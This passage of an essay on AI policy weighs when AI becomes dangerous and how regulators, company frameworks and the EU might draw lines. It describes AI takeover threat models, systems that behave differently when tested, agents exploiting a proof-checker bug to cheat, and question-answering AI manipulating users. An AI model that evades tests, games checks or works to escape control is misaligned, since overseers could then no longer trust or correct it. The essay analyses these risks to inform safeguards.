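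Treating the date of a narrower milestone as the date of danger would be just as wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Carlsmith accepted the same trade-off when he set his own threshold low.

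Forecasters could avoid the problem by asking about disempowerment directly. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* suggests forecasting either the date of human disempowerment or an earlier "point of no return". It also recommends asking for the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every previous year's. If AI seized all available resources, the economy might collapse but energy use would still rise, so comparing the two forecasts could show how likely people think a takeover is. That comparison would miss an AI that overpowered humanity without first building industry. A point of no return would be even harder to use, because people might not know they had passed it.

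## What the answer changes for threat models and safeguards

A government that can't tell when a dangerous AI system will arrive still has to decide which systems to guard against. A rule that covers only general systems would miss a narrow AI system with superhuman hacking skills. Extending the rule to every system that can plan would also bring in self-driving cars.

### Three threat models

| Threat model | Abilities needed | Likely first harm | Warning signs | Main safeguard |
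|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly competent agent | Planning, skill in many fields, a good and current understanding of people | A hidden operation inside the company that runs it | Altered records, or different behaviour under test | Monitoring and strict limits on what it can reach |
| Agent with an uneven profile | Planning, one superhuman skill that brings power, ordinary knowledge of the rest | A break-in or attack that does great damage before people contain it | Very high scores on one dangerous skill, and unauthorised shortcuts | Tests of that skill, isolation, and better defences in that field |
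| Capable tool directed by people | One or more dangerous skills; people supply the plan | A crime, a coup or a military attack | Suspicious requests, purchases or payments | Checks on users, access controls and policing |

Testing for a dangerous skill helps against both the uneven agent and the tool, since each would be harmless without that skill. Isolating a system from the internet helps much less against a tool than against an agent, because the tool's user can take the results elsewhere.

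The warning signs are least reliable for the broadly competent agent. A strategically aware system with bad objectives may have reason to behave well while people are testing it, whereas planes and rockets, as Carlsmith points out, don't try to look safer than they are. Simple systems can also produce misleading test results. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, and some still got through. These organisms understood nothing, so a narrow system's good test results need as much scrutiny as a general one's.

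Breadth can also make a system safer. *From AGI to ASI* describes a case study in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters, and the researchers thought that giving them a way to do either could have contained the problem. An agent that knew only about proofs could hardly have recognised the cheating or known whom to tell.

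### Keeping systems narrow

In section 4.3.2 of his report, Carlsmith considers making systems as specialised as possible. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a versatile one and about as useful for curing cancer. People could predict and correct its behaviour more easily. It would also have more trouble getting and keeping power, so it would have more reason to cooperate. Another option is a system with broad skills that makes strategically aware plans only for a narrow set of inputs.

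Carlsmith expects pressure towards general AI systems even though specialised ones can be better at their jobs, just as people carry a phone because it does many things, even though the best separate cameras and torches are better. A factory owner who changes products would rather not buy new robots, and most people would prefer one assistant to separate ones for email, travel and research. Some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, may offer too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers may need to train a general system first. If many specialists coordinate well enough, they may together act as a general agent.

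Specialisation works as a safeguard only if the speciality doesn't itself bring power. Carlsmith's example of an AI cancer researcher shows how hard that is to ensure, because he also warns that a system skilled in science could design a new virus. The danger depends on which biology the AI researcher knows and whether it can order materials or only write reports. If a few strong abilities plus planning are enough for disempowerment, regulators can't treat narrowness as a sign of safety and have to consider what a system specialises in. If disempowerment requires broad abilities, a narrow system could still kill many people, but the survivors would probably regain control.

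A narrow system may also not stay narrow. In Carlsmith's example, Bob becomes more likely to consider robbing bank accounts once he learns to hack into them. Developers can reduce this risk by freezing a system's internal parameters after training, but customers may want systems that remember and learn. Competition also pushes developers to make their best systems more capable, so a safeguard that relies on a system's limited abilities may soon stop working. Carlsmith suggests using limited systems to devise better safeguards, though he warns that those systems may not have adequate plans either.

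Developers can instead restrict a system's opportunities, as employers do. Carlsmith imagines hiring Bob as a contractor, paying him for his work and keeping him away from the company's bank account. The law gives Bob a further reason not to steal. These safeguards may fail if Bob is good enough at hacking or avoiding detection. For an agent with uneven abilities, the safest barriers are therefore those that rely on its weaknesses. A bank that feared a superhuman hacker could require two employees to meet in person before approving a large transfer.

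### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow narrow systems and regulate them less, but narrowness is not his only criterion. He argues that risk is most acute in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting without much human oversight. Generality means having a wide scope, including tasks the system never trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Intelligence is high if the system matches human experts at what it does best.

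He proposes that developers of systems with all three properties should be liable for any harm, even if they were not careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee control of it. He also proposes rules that get stricter the more of these properties a system has.

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
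| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe enough |
| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |

An autonomous hacking system with superhuman skill in that field alone would be strong in autonomy and intelligence. Its developer would have to register it and have it audited, but could train it without approval and, because it is narrow, could avoid strict liability. These rules are too lenient if such an agent can disempower people, or even just cause a catastrophe, since it might escape before the audit. An expert virology system that acts only on request would face even lighter rules. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it should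 probably go in a higher tier, which means adding a test for dangerous knowledge in one field.

The same tiers look too strict for MuZero, the game-playing program that Carlsmith counts as a planner, because it has no model of anyone who might switch it off. Aguirre lists MuZero as strong in both generality and intelligence, so its developer would need registration, a safety case and audits.

Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that people might easily make a very general and capable system autonomous. He would therefore count a system as passive only if it remained largely unable to act even after modest modification.

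As a backstop, he would ban any model that used more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use, until countries agreed to lift the limit. Officials could enforce this without deciding what "general" means. But a dangerous specialist might need far less computing power, and better algorithms would weaken the limit for every kind of system. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, developers could match a model at the training limit with a hundredth of the computation after

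log 100 / log 2.5 ≈ 5 years.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that could know a great deal about the world but would have no goals, and whose only action would be to give probabilities in answer to questions. They claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it) to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these three pillars of agency, as they call them, would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

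It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. The probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is ideally

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over all theories T. A theory gets more weight, P(T | D), if it predicts the data well and is short. A theory that needs ten extra bits to write down starts with 1,024 times less weight. Bengio and colleagues think this would make theories with hidden goals unlikely, because describing the goals would take extra bits.

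Averaging over theories also makes the system more cautious. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 30% chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it none. A system that settled on the second theory would approve the action. The Scientist AI would report the average, 15%, and a developer with a 1% limit would block the action. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to check other AIs' proposed actions. They say the checker must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so guarding a broadly competent agent would require a very capable Scientist AI.

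A Scientist AI might understand coups better than any historian, and its designers want it to be able to predict how dangerous agents behave. But it would not meet Carlsmith's criteria, because it would not make plans.

People could still use a Scientist AI to make plans. A user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The user and the system would then form an agent, without anyone changing the system. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use the system to design biological weapons or propaganda. In the earlier example, the woman who takes over the world with a paperclip-making AI had to come up with her own strategy, but a Scientist AI could give her one. Removing agency therefore does little to reduce the risk in the third threat model and may increase it. Bengio and colleagues propose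 using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they stress that laws and treaties are also necessary.

Agency could also return without anyone intending it. Suppose two candidates are running in an election, and publishing a forecast that one of them will win would make that candidate win. Either forecast would then be accurate, and the system's choice between them would decide the election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead how likely each result would be if nobody saw the forecast.

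*From AGI to ASI* goes further and treats a question-answering machine that interacts with the world over time as an agent whose actions are its text. If its goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable or to manipulate users into asking easier questions. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training on a fixed dataset, so that the system can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. This answers the objection only if developers keep to it, and a company might well be tempted to keep training the system on the outcomes of its forecasts.

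Even if the Scientist AI works, companies may prefer agents because human supervision is slow and expensive. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the systems with the greatest impact will be fully autonomous. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this and designed the Scientist AI to serve as a check on agents as well as an alternative to them. They also think an agent with narrow knowledge, such as one that operates drug-discovery equipment, might be safe if its abilities are limited enough, but they warn that several narrow agents could collude.

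### Regulating the properties as a cluster

An earlier proposal would have regulators look for agency and awareness directly. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) grouped agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning as "Property X". They compared capability to the energy a country generates, and Property X to the carbon emitted in generating it. A country can generate a lot of energy safely if its emissions are low, and they argued that AI could likewise bring most of its benefits while staying low in Property X.

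They rated some existing systems to show that experts could apply the idea. They rated AlphaFold and Tesla's self-driving software "none/low", ChatGPT "low/medium", and Cicero, the Diplomacy player, "medium". Only Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, got "high". They credited Cicero with planning in one restricted domain, and Gato with planning and strategic awareness in each of many domains. The range of domains seems to have helped raise Gato's score, although the definition of Property X doesn't mention generality. Gato also performed poorly on most of its tasks, and nothing suggests that it understood power over people. Neither system was strategically aware on Carlsmith's definition.

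Matteucci and colleagues admitted that nobody could yet measure Property X directly. Testing for it would be intrusive and expensive, so they suggested testing only systems that looked highly capable, judging by signs such as computing power, number of parameters, energy use and lack of human supervision. Most of these signs point to large general models, so a small specialised system could be missed, though they noted that some research might produce sophisticated systems with little computing power. Such judgements also date quickly. In 2023 they described ChatGPT as having no agency, and companies now sell models of the same kind as agents.

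They wanted an independent regulator with technical experts, the power to inspect sites and interview staff, and protection from industry pressure. It could borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on random sampling and remote surveillance because it can't inspect every fuel rod.

### How companies and the EU draw the line

The rules that companies and the European Union adopted in 2025 mostly list specific dangers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels at which a company should add safeguards. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. All four documents may be revised, so the table describes each as of the date given.

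| Rules | Abilities in one domain | Planning or awareness | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control | No trigger |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, as areas for research | No trigger |
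| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, AI research | No separate trigger | No trigger |
| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control | The code covers only general-purpose models |

None of these companies made its safeguards conditional on AGI. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would have triggered them even if it was poor at everything else. This fits the defender's view that a few strong abilities can be dangerous. Automated AI research fits that view less well, because it could soon lead to general systems.

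Google DeepMind's awareness trigger comes closest to Carlsmith's criteria, though it concerns situational awareness more than knowledge about power. Situational awareness is a sensible place to set an early warning if a system can begin to resist control long before it could take over.

The EU's AI Act starts from generality, defining a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A powerful model that only designed viruses could fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was. The Act also exempts military AI, which would include Garfinkel's armed drone. Aguirre criticises how the Act handles general systems, because it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence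 as an unacceptable risk or prevent anyone from developing them.

### What each mistake would cost

Regulators who wait for general AI may be caught unprepared by a narrower system, and they may never get a clear signal to act. Bengio and colleagues suggest that there may never be an "AGI moment", only a steady increase in risk as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve. Waiting could also be a mistake that regulators cannot correct. Carlsmith thinks that misaligned APS systems are more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, which spreads and becomes harder to stop, than a collapsed bridge, which does limited damage. He writes that a facility storing a virus that might kill nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack.

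That comparison justifies extreme caution only for systems that could spread out of control. Applying the same standard to every capable planner would burden self-driving cars, game-playing programs and factory robots. Matteucci and colleagues expected limits on agency and planning to cause the greatest losses in long-term financial planning, national security, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. *From AGI to ASI* reports that opponents of slowing AI down point to delays in medicine, climate science and economic growth, which they think could themselves destabilise societies. Safety work would also suffer, because inspectors would spend time auditing programs like MuZero instead of systems that can break into power stations.

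Regulators could reduce both problems by asking first whether a system has a dangerous skill, and then whether it can plan and act without people. A dangerous skill alone would call for checks on users. If the system can also plan and act without people, its developer should get approval before training it and keep it isolated, even if its abilities are narrow. Breadth matters most when regulators then decide how far to trust the evidence. A system that understands its overseers well may know what they want to see, so its good behaviour in tests should count for less.
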